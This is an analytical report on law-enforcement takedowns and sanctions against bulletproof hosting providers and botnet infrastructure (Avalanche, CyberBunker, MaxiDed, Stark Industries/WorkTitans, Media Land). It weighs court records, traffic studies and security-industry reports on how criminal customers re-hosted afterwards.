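Ife and colleagues used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software to follow Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre after takedowns in 2015. The records show which server delivered each malicious file, so a researcher can see a malware family move from one set of servers to another. Ife and colleagues found signs of displacement, and of defiance, meaning that some operators increased their activity in response to the takedown. Records of this kind could help show where Avalanche's customers went,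 but these end in September 2016, two months before police acted against Avalanche. Dridex is also not one of the 20 families on Shadowserver's list, so its behaviour is weak evidence of where those customers went. The method also follows each malware family as a whole, and several unrelated gangs may use the same one.

Police left Andromeda's domains alone in 2016, and the botnet was still running when they acted against it a year later. It seems to have survived without Avalanche's servers because its bots could still find it, though it may never have relied on Avalanche for more than part of its hosting. The other malware families would have had more trouble. A gang that kept its own malware server could rent new proxies, but its existing bots would have kept looking for domain names that the registries had blocked. To recover, the gang would have had to infect computers again with a version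 that used different names.

Avalanche's alleged leader, Gennady Kapkanov, was free for most of this time. He allegedly fired a Kalashnikov through his front door at officers who came to arrest him, and tried to escape from a fourth-floor balcony, according to Krebs on Security (2016). A judge in the Ukrainian city of Poltava then released him, saying prosecutors had not filed the proper charges, and he disappeared. AP's *Ukraine police say they've rearrested cybercrime ringleader* (2018) mentions allegations of official corruption over the release. Police found him again in Kyiv on 25 February 2018 with a passport in a false name, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Rearrests Alleged Mastermind Of Global Cybercrime Gang*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Hacker wanted by 30 countries arrested in Ukraine* (2018) reports that a court ordered him held for 60 days. It is unclear whether a court ever convicted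 him.

### Why the blocks held, and what they cost

At the end of 2018, Shadowserver wrote that the criminals had been without access to the Avalanche malware for at least three years, although only two had passed since the raids. Even two years is much longer than the two weeks Srizbi's operators needed to reach some of their bots again after McColo went offline. Disconnecting a hosting provider leaves botnet operators their domain names, but in the Avalanche operation the authorities took both the servers and the names, including names that the malware would not use for another year.

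The arrests and the seized servers must have helped too, and one operation is not enough to separate their effects. In Edwards and colleagues' comparison of 12 takedowns, the two largest lasting falls in spam senders also followed physical seizures. But Kapkanov, the alleged leader, was free for 15 months, which suggests that the blocks did not depend on keeping him in custody. If he or the customers started again elsewhere, they did so without most of the old bots, and the sinkholes would not have detected it.

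The defenders had to repeat the work every year because the infected computers kept generating new domain names. They had hoped two rounds would be enough, but police authorised a third, partly because two million addresses appeared in August 2018. This time they could not get court orders in Germany, so the FBI and the US Justice Department obtained American ones, and a German prosecutor wrote to foreign registries asking for help. The third round involved registries for 78 top-level domains, up from 60 in the first.

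In 2019 the partners covered five years at once, bringing the total to more than 4.3 million domains. This spared them annual negotiations, but they had to decide on some names years before the malware would use them, and an innocent buyer might register one in the meantime. Sorting the names may also become harder. Le Pochat and colleagues found that accuracy fell most without Whois records of who had registered a domain and when, and European privacy rules have led registries to withhold some of that information.

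How long the defenders must continue depends on how quickly owners clean their infected machines. Earlier research on the Conficker worm, which Le Pochat and colleagues review, found that owners were slow to do this and that large national cleanup campaigns made no visible difference.

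## CyberBunker: traffic and court records around the 2019 raid

Unlike Avalanche, which rented its servers from many companies, CyberBunker kept its servers in one building, a former NATO bunker at Traben-Trarbach in western Germany, until police raided it on 26 September 2019. Researchers recorded traffic to and from its IP addresses in the summer before the raid and again the following April, and a long criminal case produced dates for several of its customers. These records describe the host in detail but contain little about where its customers went after the raid.

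### From a Dutch bunker to a German one

The main defendant ran a data centre called CyberBunker from about 2000 in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands, according to the judgment on appeals in the case by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2023). The court withholds his name, but KrebsOnSecurity (2019) identified the owner as Herman Johan Xennt. In 2002 firefighters called to the bunker found a laboratory for making ecstasy. Guido Blaauw, whose company bought the building in 2011, told KrebsOnSecurity that nobody was charged over the laboratory, but that officials refused the business a licence the next year. He said the business then ran its servers from Amsterdam while telling customers for 11 years that the servers were in a bunker.

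In June 2013 a Dutch foundation chaired by the main defendant bought the German site from the federal government. The site had 13 hectares of land and a bunker with more than 300 rooms on five underground floors. The group moved its Dutch servers there in stages, but its website still implied that they were in the Netherlands. It also registered most of its IP addresses to a Dutch shell company, so investigators who looked up the host of an address found that company's name.

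Customers ordered by email without giving a name, and over 90% of the rent arrived in Bitcoin. CyberBunker promised to keep them online "no matter what" unless their content involved terrorism or child pornography, but the trial court found that some customers distributed sexual images of children. Staff left about 80% of abuse complaints unread and usually ignored the rest. When they replied, they falsely promised to stop the abuse, then assured the customer that they would try to keep the server running. They also offered the customer a new address or a paid service to hide the old one.

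### Traffic in the summer before the raid

Kopp and colleagues began with three online shops named in the indictment. They used old domain name records to find one block of CyberBunker's addresses and an archived Spamhaus listing for the same network to find two more. The three blocks held 2,304 addresses in three autonomous systems, which used a total of three upstream providers.

Some methods detect rogue hosts by their frequent changes of upstream provider in routing records. The researchers checked routing tables saved every eight hours at five collection points from June 2013 until the raid. CyberBunker's upstream providers never changed, so these methods would have missed it.

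Those providers carried the host for six years, even though Spamhaus had publicly listed its network as a home for spammers and cybercriminals. According to the BGH's judgment, staff switched off a customer's server in a few cases of repeated complaints, because they feared that the upstream provider would block their addresses or disconnect the whole bunker. This probably helped the host keep its connection. Neither source records whether anyone asked the upstream providers to end their contracts.

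Kopp and colleagues then looked at what the host carried. They had been looking up about 200 million domain names every week since 2016, and 1,159 of these had pointed to CyberBunker at some time. The names shared just 207 addresses, and one address served 372 of them. Archived copies existed for 468 of the sites:

| Type of site | Number |
|---|---|
| Blogs, with text generated automatically to attract visitors | 152 |
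| Parked domains with no real content | 112 |
| No category | 77 |
| Shops, including sellers of fake goods | 37 |
| Drugs | 33 |
| Business services | 31 |
| Other | 26 |

Only 7% of these sites were about drugs, but the list is a poor guide to the host's business because its biggest known customers ran markets on the darknet. People reach darknet sites through anonymising software, and the sites have no ordinary domain names. Lalji and Ullrich (2020) report in *Analysis of the Remnants of a Bullet Proof Hosting Provider* that after the raid, police seized a CyberBunker website that listed more than 6,000 darknet sites.

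For six weeks in June and July 2019, the researchers also collected samples of CyberBunker's traffic at a large internet provider and a large internet exchange. The samples recorded which networks exchanged data, how much and on which ports (the numbers that distinguish one kind of service from another), but not the content. The paper reports 18.9 terabytes in total and an average of 4.5 megabits per second, but 18.9 terabytes over six weeks works out at about 42 megabits per second. A misplaced decimal point would explain most of the gap. Either rate is small for a data centre and slower than many ordinary broadband lines.

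CyberBunker's machines opened connections to far more networks than connected to them, and much of this traffic used SSH, a protocol for logging in to computers remotely. The researchers traced it to a search for routers with a particular weakness, which covered the equivalent of more than 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses, or about 22.5 million in total. This is strong evidence that somebody was using the host to find machines to attack.

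The other pattern is weaker evidence. CyberBunker sent an unusual number of packets of 200 to 300 bytes, whereas web servers normally send a few very small packets and many large ones. Two other hosting companies showed no such pattern. These short, regular messages went to about 400 blocks of 256 addresses and could be commands to bots, but Kopp and colleagues could not confirm this without the packets' contents. They had looked for command traffic because the later study of the old addresses suggested it, so the two findings are not fully independent.

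### The raid, the verdicts and the appeals

The raid followed about five years of investigation, according to German press reports. Kopp and colleagues give the number of police as 600, while Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Infrastructure Never Really Dies* gives more than 650. Officers arrested seven people away from the bunker and seized about 200 servers. Lalji and Ullrich put the data seized at over two petabytes, about 15 times what German police had analysed by the time of the Avalanche raids.

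Eight people stood trial in Trier, four of them Dutch, three German and one Bulgarian, according to MyJoyOnline. On 13 December 2021 the court convicted all of them of membership in a criminal organisation. The main defendant received five years and nine months, and six others received terms ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months. The eighth received a one-year suspended sentence.

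Prosecutors had also charged them with aiding about 250,000 crimes committed by customers or users of the customers' websites, but the court acquitted them on those counts. It found that they did not know what was on the servers when the crimes took place, and in some cases it could not link a particular defendant to a particular server. The table shows when the BGH says the operators learned about the customers in the indictment. The judgment abbreviates their names, but the initials and dates match those in KrebsOnSecurity, Kopp and colleagues, and SecurityWeek's *Germany Jails Operators of 'Cyberbunker' Darknet Hub*.

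| Customer | Time at CyberBunker | Crimes counted | When the operators learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis Road, drug market | January to October 2014 | 3,955 | 26 August 2014, two days after the last counted sale |
| Fraudsters, forum for drugs, fake money and stolen data | Three periods, August 2016 to March 2017 | 214 | No evidence that they did |
| Orange Chemicals and Ace Chem Store, drug shops | December 2016 to October 2017 | 46 | Possibly 30 October 2017, a week after the last counted sale |
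| Wall Street Market, general darknet market | October 2016 to May 2019 | 239,617 | After a server seizure on 2 May 2019 |

The prosecutors appealed, and the BGH upheld the acquittals in September 2023. Under German law, people who help with a crime must know its essential features, or at least accept the possibility of that particular kind of crime, but they need not know its details. The operators accepted only that some customers were probably committing some kind of crime online, which was not specific enough. Their habit of not asking questions or reading complaints therefore protected them from conviction for aiding their customers' crimes.

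The operators were still liable on the criminal organisation charge. The BGH held that their business model included keeping a site online after they learned of specific crimes on it, and that doing so was aiding those crimes. A group organised for that purpose is a criminal organisation, even if the court cannot prove a particular act of aiding. German law shields ordinary hosts from liability for content they do not know about, but the BGH refused to extend this protection to a business designed from the start to keep criminal customers out of the authorities' reach. The FTC had used a similar argument against 3FN.

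Prosecutors asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) to relax the rule on aiding for cybercrime, but the court left that to parliament. Safferling (2023), in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*, notes that the court considered any gaps already dealt with, because parliament had made it an offence to run criminal trading platforms online. That law took effect in October 2021, too late to apply to this case.

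The BGH also rejected the trial court's calculation that 83.86% of customers used their servers for crime. The trial court had counted servers with criminal content on the day of the raid, but some customers rented several servers and some servers held several customers' sites. For example, if one criminal rents eight servers and eight honest customers share two, 80% of the servers hold criminal content but only 11% of the customers are criminals. The BGH still accepted that most of the server space had served criminal purposes throughout.

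### What still called in seven months later

Police had taken the servers, but the operators still had the three address blocks. According to Lalji and Ullrich, the operators sold the blocks to a Dutch company, Legaco, to pay their legal costs. Legaco agreed that for two weeks it would send all traffic for those addresses to the SANS Technology Institute, an American cybersecurity college. SANS Technology Institute's *'CyberBunker' Malicious Activity Continues Months After Police Raid* (2020) dates the collection to April 2020, between six and seven months after the raid.

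The researchers set up web servers and other programs on CyberBunker's old addresses to accept connections, and recorded every packet. About two megabits arrived each second, so Karim Lalji, a master's student, had to analyse a sample. He filtered out the scans and password guessing that reach any address on the internet.

The clearest sign of infected machines was a set of messages in the format of Internet Relay Chat, an old chat system that many botnets have used to send commands. The messages arrived on the port normally used for websites, which firewalls rarely block. They came from over 7,000 internet addresses and contained nearly 2,000 different computer names. One computer that Lalji followed sent a message exactly every 90 seconds all day, which no person would do.

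The count of 2,000 names is probably closer to the number of infected machines than the count of 7,000 addresses is, though two computers can have the same name. Other traffic matched the signatures of known malware, so this was not the only botnet still trying to contact its server.

Some of the remaining traffic had little to do with victims. Phishing pages that had imitated Apple, PayPal and the Royal Bank of Canada still received visits, but at least one of their domain names no longer resolved to an address, so an ordinary user could not have reached that page by clicking its link. Most requests for an old advertising network came from a search engine's crawler. Brazil was the largest source of traffic by volume, but Lalji told Dark Reading that a few large senders, some of them domain name servers, accounted for much of it.

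The infected computers had been trying to reach CyberBunker for more than six months without finding a command server. Anyone who controlled the addresses could have answered them. Police had planned for this with sinkholes in the Avalanche case, but at CyberBunker, whether criminals could do so depended on who bought the addresses. Rustock's operators had regained some of their bots when McColo's addresses came back online for a few hours, and a criminal buyer of CyberBunker's addresses might have had the same opportunity for much longer.

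The study does not measure the raid's effect on botnets. Lalji had no bot count from before the raid, and some of these bots may have lost their command servers years earlier. In December 2016, for example, the main defendant switched off a botnet's servers as soon as he read a complaint about them. Any bots left from that time would have been trying to connect for more than three years.

### What happened to the customers

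Neither traffic study can show how many customers found new hosts, or how fast. Kopp and colleagues' traffic samples end two months before the raid. The SANS data were collected after it, so they would omit the bots of any operator who had already pointed his domain name at a new server. The machines that Lalji saw belonged mostly to operators who had failed to move them, had given up on them or had lost them earlier.

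The weekly domain name lookups would show when each of the 1,159 names moved to a new address and which network it moved to, but the published analysis stops at the raid. The lookups would not track the darknet markets, whose software hides the server's location.

The customers in the court record do not help with this either, because all of them had left or closed before September 2019. Cannabis Road ended with a Dutch police operation five years earlier. Wall Street Market, which the trial court found was the world's second-largest market of its kind by the end of 2017, closed almost five months before the raid. Kopp and colleagues also name Flugsvamp, a darknet market that allegedly handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade, but do not say when CyberBunker hosted it.

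The operators of the forum Fraudsters changed hosts regularly to hide their activities, sometimes every day. They used CyberBunker from 6 August to 5 September 2016, from 11 to 20 November 2016, and from 22 November 2016 to 10 March 2017. The frequent moves and the one-day gap between the last two periods suggest that a site prepared to move could be re-hosted in a day or less.

Moving does not seem to have reduced crime on the forum. The three periods total 150 days, about a fifth of the two years covered by the indictment, and include 214 (19%) of the 1,133 crimes prosecutors listed. The crime rate was therefore about the same at CyberBunker as elsewhere. This comparison relies on the crimes investigators found and on one customer who was unusually practised at moving. A market with a large database and no copies elsewhere would have taken longer to move.

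Hosting costs were not much of an obstacle either. By the end, Wall Street Market was paying CyberBunker €3,735 a month, while its operators earned €100,000 to €150,000 a month in commission. A new host charging three times as much would have taken at most about 11% of their commission.

### What the raid cost and what it yielded

The case took about five years of investigation, a raid by at least 600 officers, more than a year in court and almost two more years of appeals. The operators' traceable income was modest by comparison. The trial court found that about €1.03 million in server rent had reached the main defendant's bank account between January 2014 and July 2018, roughly €19,000 a month. It ordered him to pay back €867,876 of this and confiscated the bunker site. KrebsOnSecurity mentioned reports that police had seized $41 million, but that figure may come from Wall Street Market's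 turnover, which the court put at about €41 million.

The seized servers and a full confession from the second-in-command helped convict the operators. The servers were less useful against the customers. Jörg Angerer, a senior prosecutor, said shortly before the verdict that the raid had led to 227 further investigations of customers, but that most had been closed because investigators could not identify the people involved. Anonymous orders and Bitcoin payments still hid customers' identities after police had the disks. The Avalanche databases had a similar weakness.

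No one has measured how much crime the raid prevented. The 243,832 crimes in the table all took place before it. Any benefit came from interrupting the remaining customers and stopping the operators. The second effect is more plausible, because the owner had already lost one bunker, carried on from Amsterdam, and then bought a bigger one. Persuading his upstream providers to drop him would have cost far less, but he could then have looked for new ones, as McColo did within four days.

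## Business and routing records: how hosts were replaced

CyberBunker's records held little about where its customers went, but business and routing records from other hosts fill part of that gap. When Dutch and Thai police closed the reseller MaxiDed in May 2018, they seized seven years of its order and payment records. In 2025, security researchers used public directories of internet addresses to follow another host, Stark Industries, as it moved its network from company to company around EU sanctions. MaxiDed could have replaced almost any of its suppliers, but Stark's network ended up with a single Dutch company, which the sanctions did not cover, as its link to the internet.

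### How MaxiDed's marketplace worked

MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, began advertising servers in 2011 on which customers could break the usual rules. After the seizure, Noroozian and colleagues studied its revived order system. The records matched archived copies of the shop's pages and a police wiretap that had run for more than two years, so the operators probably had not falsified them.

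Almost all the servers on which MaxiDed allowed abuse came from outside merchants, 14 in all. A sale worked like this:

1. A merchant finds a server at an ordinary hosting company, often by copying an offer from its website, and lists it on MaxiDed at a higher price. The merchant ticks the kinds of abuse it will tolerate, from pirated films to DDoS attacks.
2. A customer pays MaxiDed in advance and never learns that a merchant is involved.
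3. The merchant rents the server from the hosting company. MaxiDed keeps 20% of the price and passes on the rest.
4. If the hosting company shuts the server down after complaints, the customer loses the remaining rent, and can pay MaxiDed extra to set the system up again elsewhere.

The hosting company at the start of this chain may not know that MaxiDed exists. The security company Trend Micro says this arrangement is common and that many rogue hosts own no servers and act only as marketplaces. MaxiDed's staff also sold servers for uses they kept off the public list. Before the takedown, one of the researchers asked in the shop's live chat for servers to run malware, spam and botnets, and staff sent links to suitable offers.

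Only 6,782 people ever paid for a server, and about two-thirds of them bought at least one that allowed abuse. They paid little extra for the permission. A typical virtual server, which is a share of a larger machine, cost $35 a month with abuse allowed and $25 without. A whole machine cost $146 with abuse allowed and $95 without. Only the riskiest uses were expensive. Servers that let customers forge sender addresses, which attacks through reflectors require, cost a median of $174, compared with $50 for all servers that did not allow abuse.

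Noroozian and colleagues put MaxiDed's revenue at $3.4 million over seven years, about $500 per paying customer. MaxiDed paid $3.1 million to merchants and hosting companies. The remaining $280,000 had to cover staff, offices and equipment, so the true profit was smaller, and payments exceeded revenue in both 2017 and 2018. The owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed images of child sexual abuse among other things and made about $4.4 million. DepFile ran on servers ordered through MaxiDed and left about $399,000 of those bills unpaid. The researchers speculate that the owners valued MaxiDed mainly as a cheap and safe source of servers for DepFile.

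### Looking for a choke point

A choke point is a supplier or service whose loss would stop the business. The researchers looked for one among the hosting companies, merchants and payment services.

Fifteen of the 394 hosting companies supplied half the servers that allowed abuse, but the other 379 could probably have replaced them. The researchers counted suppliers for five merchants, who together made 94% of the 9,439 sales, so half of their trade was about 4,400 servers. If the 15 had refused further orders, each of the other companies would have had to supply only about 12 more servers over seven years. The 15 also offered nothing unique, since the two leading merchants had only five of them in common. MaxiDed also had more offers than it needed. On the day police closed it, 2,921 of its packages allowed abuse, but it had never run more than 1,620 servers at once, including lawful ones.

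The hosting companies would also have had trouble recognising the trade. Alrwais and colleagues' method for finding rogue resellers relies on directory entries for the blocks that resellers rent. Noroozian and colleagues checked servers at 22 reputable companies and found such an entry for only 24% of the servers. None of the entries named MaxiDed.

Two merchants offered 89% of the MaxiDed packages that allowed abuse. The paper gives their share of sales as 70% in its analysis and 94% in its discussion. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the paper also gives 94% as the share for the top five together. Losing both merchants would have hurt MaxiDed, but outsiders could not have identified them without its internal files. The merchants probably lost little beyond unpaid earnings when MaxiDed was shut down, and they could have moved their offers to another marketplace.

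Payments were a better target in the early years. Customers paid 44% of revenue through WebMoney, an online payment service, and 39% directly in bitcoin. PayPal became hard for MaxiDed to use in 2015, and MaxiDed dropped it in early 2018. Meanwhile it added eight cryptocurrencies, and the researchers concluded that cutting off customers' payments was no longer a simple option. But they found that MaxiDed paid its merchants only through WebMoney and one other service. Closing those accounts might have interrupted the trade even in 2018, at least until the merchants agreed to take cryptocurrency.

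Shutting down individual servers achieved very little. Hosting companies ended 19% of the leases early, and customers adapted by renting for shorter periods when the risk was higher. Customers who wanted to forge addresses typically paid for 31 days at a time. About one in five of their servers was shut down, and they then lost a median of six days, worth about $34 at the median price, so the expected loss was $6 or $7 per lease. Customers who already moved about once a month would not have needed long to find another host after MaxiDed closed, but its records end with the seizure and nobody appears to have traced those customers.

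Noroozian and colleagues suggest raising costs, because MaxiDed's profit margin was so thin. By their figures, a 9% rise in what it paid its suppliers would have wiped out the $280,000 profit. I expect less from this than they do, because the owners had already kept the company running at a loss and could have continued as long as DepFile earned millions. The researchers also suggest closing the platform itself, as the police did. Although they describe such operations as rare and hard to repeat, the researchers think a credible threat of prosecution would at least force the operators to spend more on hiding.

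### Stark Industries changes its name

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered Stark Industries Solutions in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It quickly became a major source of DDoS attacks by the pro-Russian group NoName057(16). Recorded Future, a company that sells data on malicious networks, reported in *One Step Ahead* that Stark was mainly a brand under which resellers sold servers belonging to the brothers' Moldovan company, PQ.Hosting.

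On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers for enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the EU had also sanctioned PQ.Hosting, but the entries reproduced by Recorded Future cover only Stark and the brothers. Recorded Future calls the omission of PQ.Hosting a possible critical gap.

Stark owned its address blocks, so its moves appear as dated changes in the public Whois directory of RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe. In the table, the entries up to June 2025 come from Recorded Future's reading of that directory and of company records. GreyNoise, another security company, supplied the traffic dates. The events of 2026 come from KrebsOnSecurity (2026) and *Хостингу негде упасть*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

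| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | A new company, UFO Hosting, registers in Russia |
| 13 April | Most of the blocks later found at UFO Hosting pass to it from Stark |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports a leaked EU document that lists the brothers for sanctions |
| 13 May | A new Moldovan firm, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the directory |
| 16 May | Stark's autonomous system is in PQ Hosting Plus's name |
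| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers |
| 28–29 May | A Dutch firm, WorkTitans, appears in the directory and starts receiving the blocks; PQ.Hosting announces that it is now THE.Hosting |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own autonomous system |
| 25 August–10 November | Malicious scanning moves from the old autonomous system to the new one |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two men and seize over 800 servers |
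| 2 June 2026 | A data centre cuts the power to MIRhosting, WorkTitans' internet provider |

The brothers had 12 days' public warning, and PQ Hosting Plus appeared five days into it. The dates only partly support the usual explanation that this warning made the sanctions fail. The Russian blocks had moved almost four weeks before the leak. Recorded Future believes the owners already expected sanctions in April, though they may also have wanted to separate their Russian business for other reasons. WorkTitans entered the directory eight days after the sanctions took effect, a move the brothers could apparently have made without any warning because WorkTitans was not on the sanctions list. An unannounced listing would have worked better only if the registry had also frozen the directory entries that day. Recorded Future similarly says that hosts controlling their own registry entries can rebrand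 easily unless RIPE NCC intervenes.

Although WorkTitans owned a hosting network, its website presented it as a recruitment agency, with a vacancy search that did not work. Dutch authorities later described the company as newly established, but KrebsOnSecurity obtained incorporation papers dating it to 2019. It may have been an existing shell company put to a new use. Recorded Future found the same email address on the accounts controlling the directory entries of PQ.Hosting, UFO Hosting and THE.Hosting, and traced it to a Russian network operator.

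A larger omission from the EU's entries was MIRhosting, a Dutch provider. In May 2024, a year before the sanctions, KrebsOnSecurity had identified MIRhosting and PQ.Hosting as Stark's two main connections to the rest of the internet. The directory entry for WorkTitans, Stark's successor, named ten networks with which it planned to exchange traffic, but KrebsOnSecurity found that all its connectivity came through MIRhosting. WorkTitans therefore had one upstream provider, compared with McColo's two, and nobody made MIRhosting stop carrying its traffic until a year after the sanctions.

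### Following the traffic

Directory entries show who claims to run a network, which may differ from who uses it. GreyNoise runs sensors worldwide that record machines scanning the internet for weaknesses. It saw scanning from Stark's old autonomous system peak between mid-August and mid-September 2025, drop sharply in the week of 20 October and almost stop by 10 November. Scanning from WorkTitans' system began to grow in late August and continued.

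The users also look largely the same. Of 35 VPN services (which hide a user's address) that GreyNoise saw on the old system, 24 were on the new one, along with nine others. The company also compared fingerprints of how each machine opens a connection, which depend on its equipment and operating system, and found that many matched. The trade site webhosting.today (2026) concluded that these were the same physical machines. The matches don't prove this, because two servers of the same type running the same software can have the same fingerprint.

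The new company name took nine days, while moving the traffic took nearly six months from the date of the sanctions. The delay did not harm customers because the old network kept running until they had moved, so re-hosting time was close to zero.

Some customers left anyway. In a comment on KrebsOnSecurity's September 2025 article, a reader who runs servers said that abusive traffic from Stark's network had fallen sharply and moved to unrelated hosts rather than to Stark's successors. The reader thought that customers had become too nervous to stay. One person's server logs are weak evidence, and the comment seems to predate the October drop that GreyNoise recorded. But the same explanation fits the 11 VPN services that did not reappear.

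NoName057(16) also kept operating through 2025 despite a separate police operation. In July, European investigators disabled more than 100 of its servers, according to The Insider's *Нидерланды изъяли 800 серверов у компаний, помогавших пророссийским хакерам*. In November, the group claimed attacks on Danish government bodies during the week of local elections. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant said it had seen data in which WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the most-used networks in those attacks. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic peaks and had received no complaints.

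### The seizure a year later

FIOD, the Dutch financial crime agency, arrested a 57-year-old from Amsterdam and a 39-year-old from The Hague on 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions. DutchNews' *Two Dutch men arrested for aiding Russian cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators seized the servers from data centres in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk. FIOD did not name the companies, but de Volkskrant identified them as WorkTitans and MIRhosting.

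FIOD believes that the older man's company served as a front for the sanctioned entities, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*. The other man's company allegedly connected the first company's servers to the internet, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Both men left custody after questioning and remain suspects, according to CNews' *Власти Нидерландов конфисковали 800 серверов у компании с предположительно российскими корнями* (2026). Andrey Nesterenko, the founder of MIRhosting, denies evading sanctions. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. The directory records are inconsistent with this for the address blocks, but they would not show a sale of machines. A court will have to decide whether the date matters, since investigators also suspect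 the companies of supplying services to the brothers afterwards.

From 19 May, users of THE.Hosting, UFO.Hosting and a third brand, GEO.Hosting, complained that their servers, the control panel and the billing system were down, according to Xakep's *Правоохранительные органы Нидерландов изъяли 800 серверов из-за нарушения санкций ЕС* (2026). The hosts then told them that their infrastructure in the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and the United States was permanently lost. They promised compensation and new servers in other places, but some customers said they never received a server, and others had lost their data. Dutch investigators cannot have seized the servers in the United States. Perhaps suppliers there cut the company off, or it could no longer manage its remote servers after losing the central ones.

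The damage spread further on 2 June, when the data centre company nLighten switched off MIRhosting's racks without warning its customers. Kommersant reports that this hit dozens of hosting companies and VPN services, and that one of the hosts had at least 15,000 websites. Some customers could not reach their backups because they were in the same racks. One VPN company had copies elsewhere and moved its service to new servers. Its director said the company now planned to use providers without links to Russia. Like the 3FN shutdown, which took a similar number of sites offline, the power cut must have affected many people who had done nothing wrong.

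The seizure did not remove the address blocks, which are directory entries and routes that can point to servers anywhere. A reader commented under KrebsOnSecurity's report on the raid that THE.Hosting's network was still running. No public account appears to trace the blocks after May 2026, so it isn't known whether they have passed to another company, as CyberBunker's did.

### Zservers, Aeza, CrazyRDP and Media Land

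Four other hosts faced sanctions, seizure or both in 2025. In February, governments sanctioned Zservers and Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers, so it did not have the year that Stark had to rearrange its business. Police seized CrazyRDP's servers in November. There is no public trace of either host's customers like the one for Stark, so it is unclear how quickly they found new hosts or whether the hosts' operators were involved.

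The United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025 for hosting ransomware, password-stealing programs, and a drug market. In November, less than five months later, governments publicly revealed that Aeza was using a British front company, Hypercore. Aeza may have had this replacement ready within days of the sanctions.

Alexander Volosovik, who is accused of running the hosting provider Media Land, sold hosting on criminal forums as "Yalishanda". KrebsOnSecurity's *Meet the World’s Biggest ‘Bulletproof’ Hoster* (2019) pointed to his likely identity six years before the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned his companies on 19 November 2025. The sanctions did not stop his fast-flux service, a system similar to Avalanche's. In April 2026 the security company Intel 471 was still tracking 2,240 customer domains on it, across 179 IP addresses at 19 hosting companies.

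The service ran into trouble late that month for another reason. A customer complained on the Exploit forum that it had been down for days, and the forum banned Yalishanda. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) cites a Moscow court record of 30 April about an appeal against his house arrest in a payment fraud case. Nothing in the record links the case to the Western sanctions.

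Intel 471 checked the 2,240 domains again in June. Of these, 1,156 (52%) still pointed to infrastructure it knew to be Yalishanda's, 283 (13%) were active elsewhere and 801 (36%) were no longer active. The company's conclusion that about 80% of the infrastructure and domains stayed in operation overstates the result, because it counts only the domains still active in June. Not all of the 801 inactive domains were lost because of the arrest, though. Many probably served phishing sites, which seldom last long, and Intel 471 gives no figure for how many domains normally disappear in two months.

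Of the domains that moved, 84 went to Cloudflare, a large American company that sits between websites and their visitors. Intel 471 takes this as a sign that some customers would rather risk detection at a mainstream company than stay with underground hosts. After the outage, a reseller called "reming" started his own service, where hundreds of domains appeared, many of them used for phishing. Another new service, from a seller called "fluxy", is less clearly a replacement because it opened in late March, a month before the outage.

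| Host | Measure | Evidence of re-hosting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, May 2025 | Dutch company takes over the network | Nine days, without a known outage |
| WorkTitans | Seizure and arrests, May 2026 | Replacement servers promised, some never delivered | Unknown |
| Zservers | Sanctions and seizure, February 2025 | None known | Unknown |
| Aeza | US sanctions, July 2025 | British front company | Under five months |
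| CrazyRDP | Seizure, November 2025 | None known | Unknown |
| Media Land | Sanctions, November 2025 | Service still running in April 2026 | No move needed |
| Media Land | Operator's house arrest, April 2026 | 52% of domains on old infrastructure, 13% active elsewhere | Within two months |

In all three cases where governments used sanctions alone, the host kept operating. Stark and Aeza changed their company names and the people in charge, while Media Land's fast-flux service apparently did not need to change anything. When authorities seized the servers and data of Stark's successor, its customers were having problems by the next day. This comparison of sanctions and seizure relies mostly on that one operation, since the results of the Zservers and CrazyRDP seizures are unknown, and the arrests may have disrupted the host as much as the loss of its servers did.

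In October 2026 the host Virtualine lost most of its servers and the FBI seized its main domain, according to CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026). This case may eventually help show how hosts are replaced. In 2025, the reader who had watched Stark's traffic also saw Virtualine lose several address blocks, and said the malicious traffic moved to three newcomers.

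### What a forced move costs

Supporters of these operations can accept that hosts return and still argue that each forced move makes the business more expensive, exposes the people behind it and creates evidence. The case against Stark's successor is the best example. The sanctions took no servers offline in May 2025, but they made it an offence to supply the brothers. That gave FIOD, which investigates financial crime, a charge that did not depend on proving what any customer had done with a server, the point on which German prosecutors had failed against CyberBunker's operators.

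The move to WorkTitans also revealed new people. In September 2025 KrebsOnSecurity used its incorporation papers, phone numbers and email addresses to connect it with MIRhosting, and named the two men whom FIOD arrested eight months later, though FIOD may already have known about them. A consultant at the British security company Acumen Cyber, quoted in Fakty's *У Нідерландах вилучили 800 серверів, які хакери РФ використовували для атак* (2026), thinks pro-Russian hackers depend on Western infrastructure much more than they admit and are vulnerable to police there, even if blocking them often takes a long time. The year between the sanctions and the seizure is an example of that delay, and the attacks on Denmark happened during it.

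There is less support for the claim about costs. Operators had learned to replace servers quickly after McColo, and Stark's owners could reuse an existing Dutch company. GreyNoise found that the new network did the same amount of scanning from fewer addresses. Losing customers' trust may be more expensive. Intel 471 saw regular customers abandon Yalishanda, possibly more because they had lost confidence in him than because of the outage. It also expects new hosts to be weaker and more careless at first, which should give investigators more to work with. But established hosts may start accepting only customers who come with a recommendation, as one called "ccweb" appears to have done in mid-2025, which would make them harder to study.

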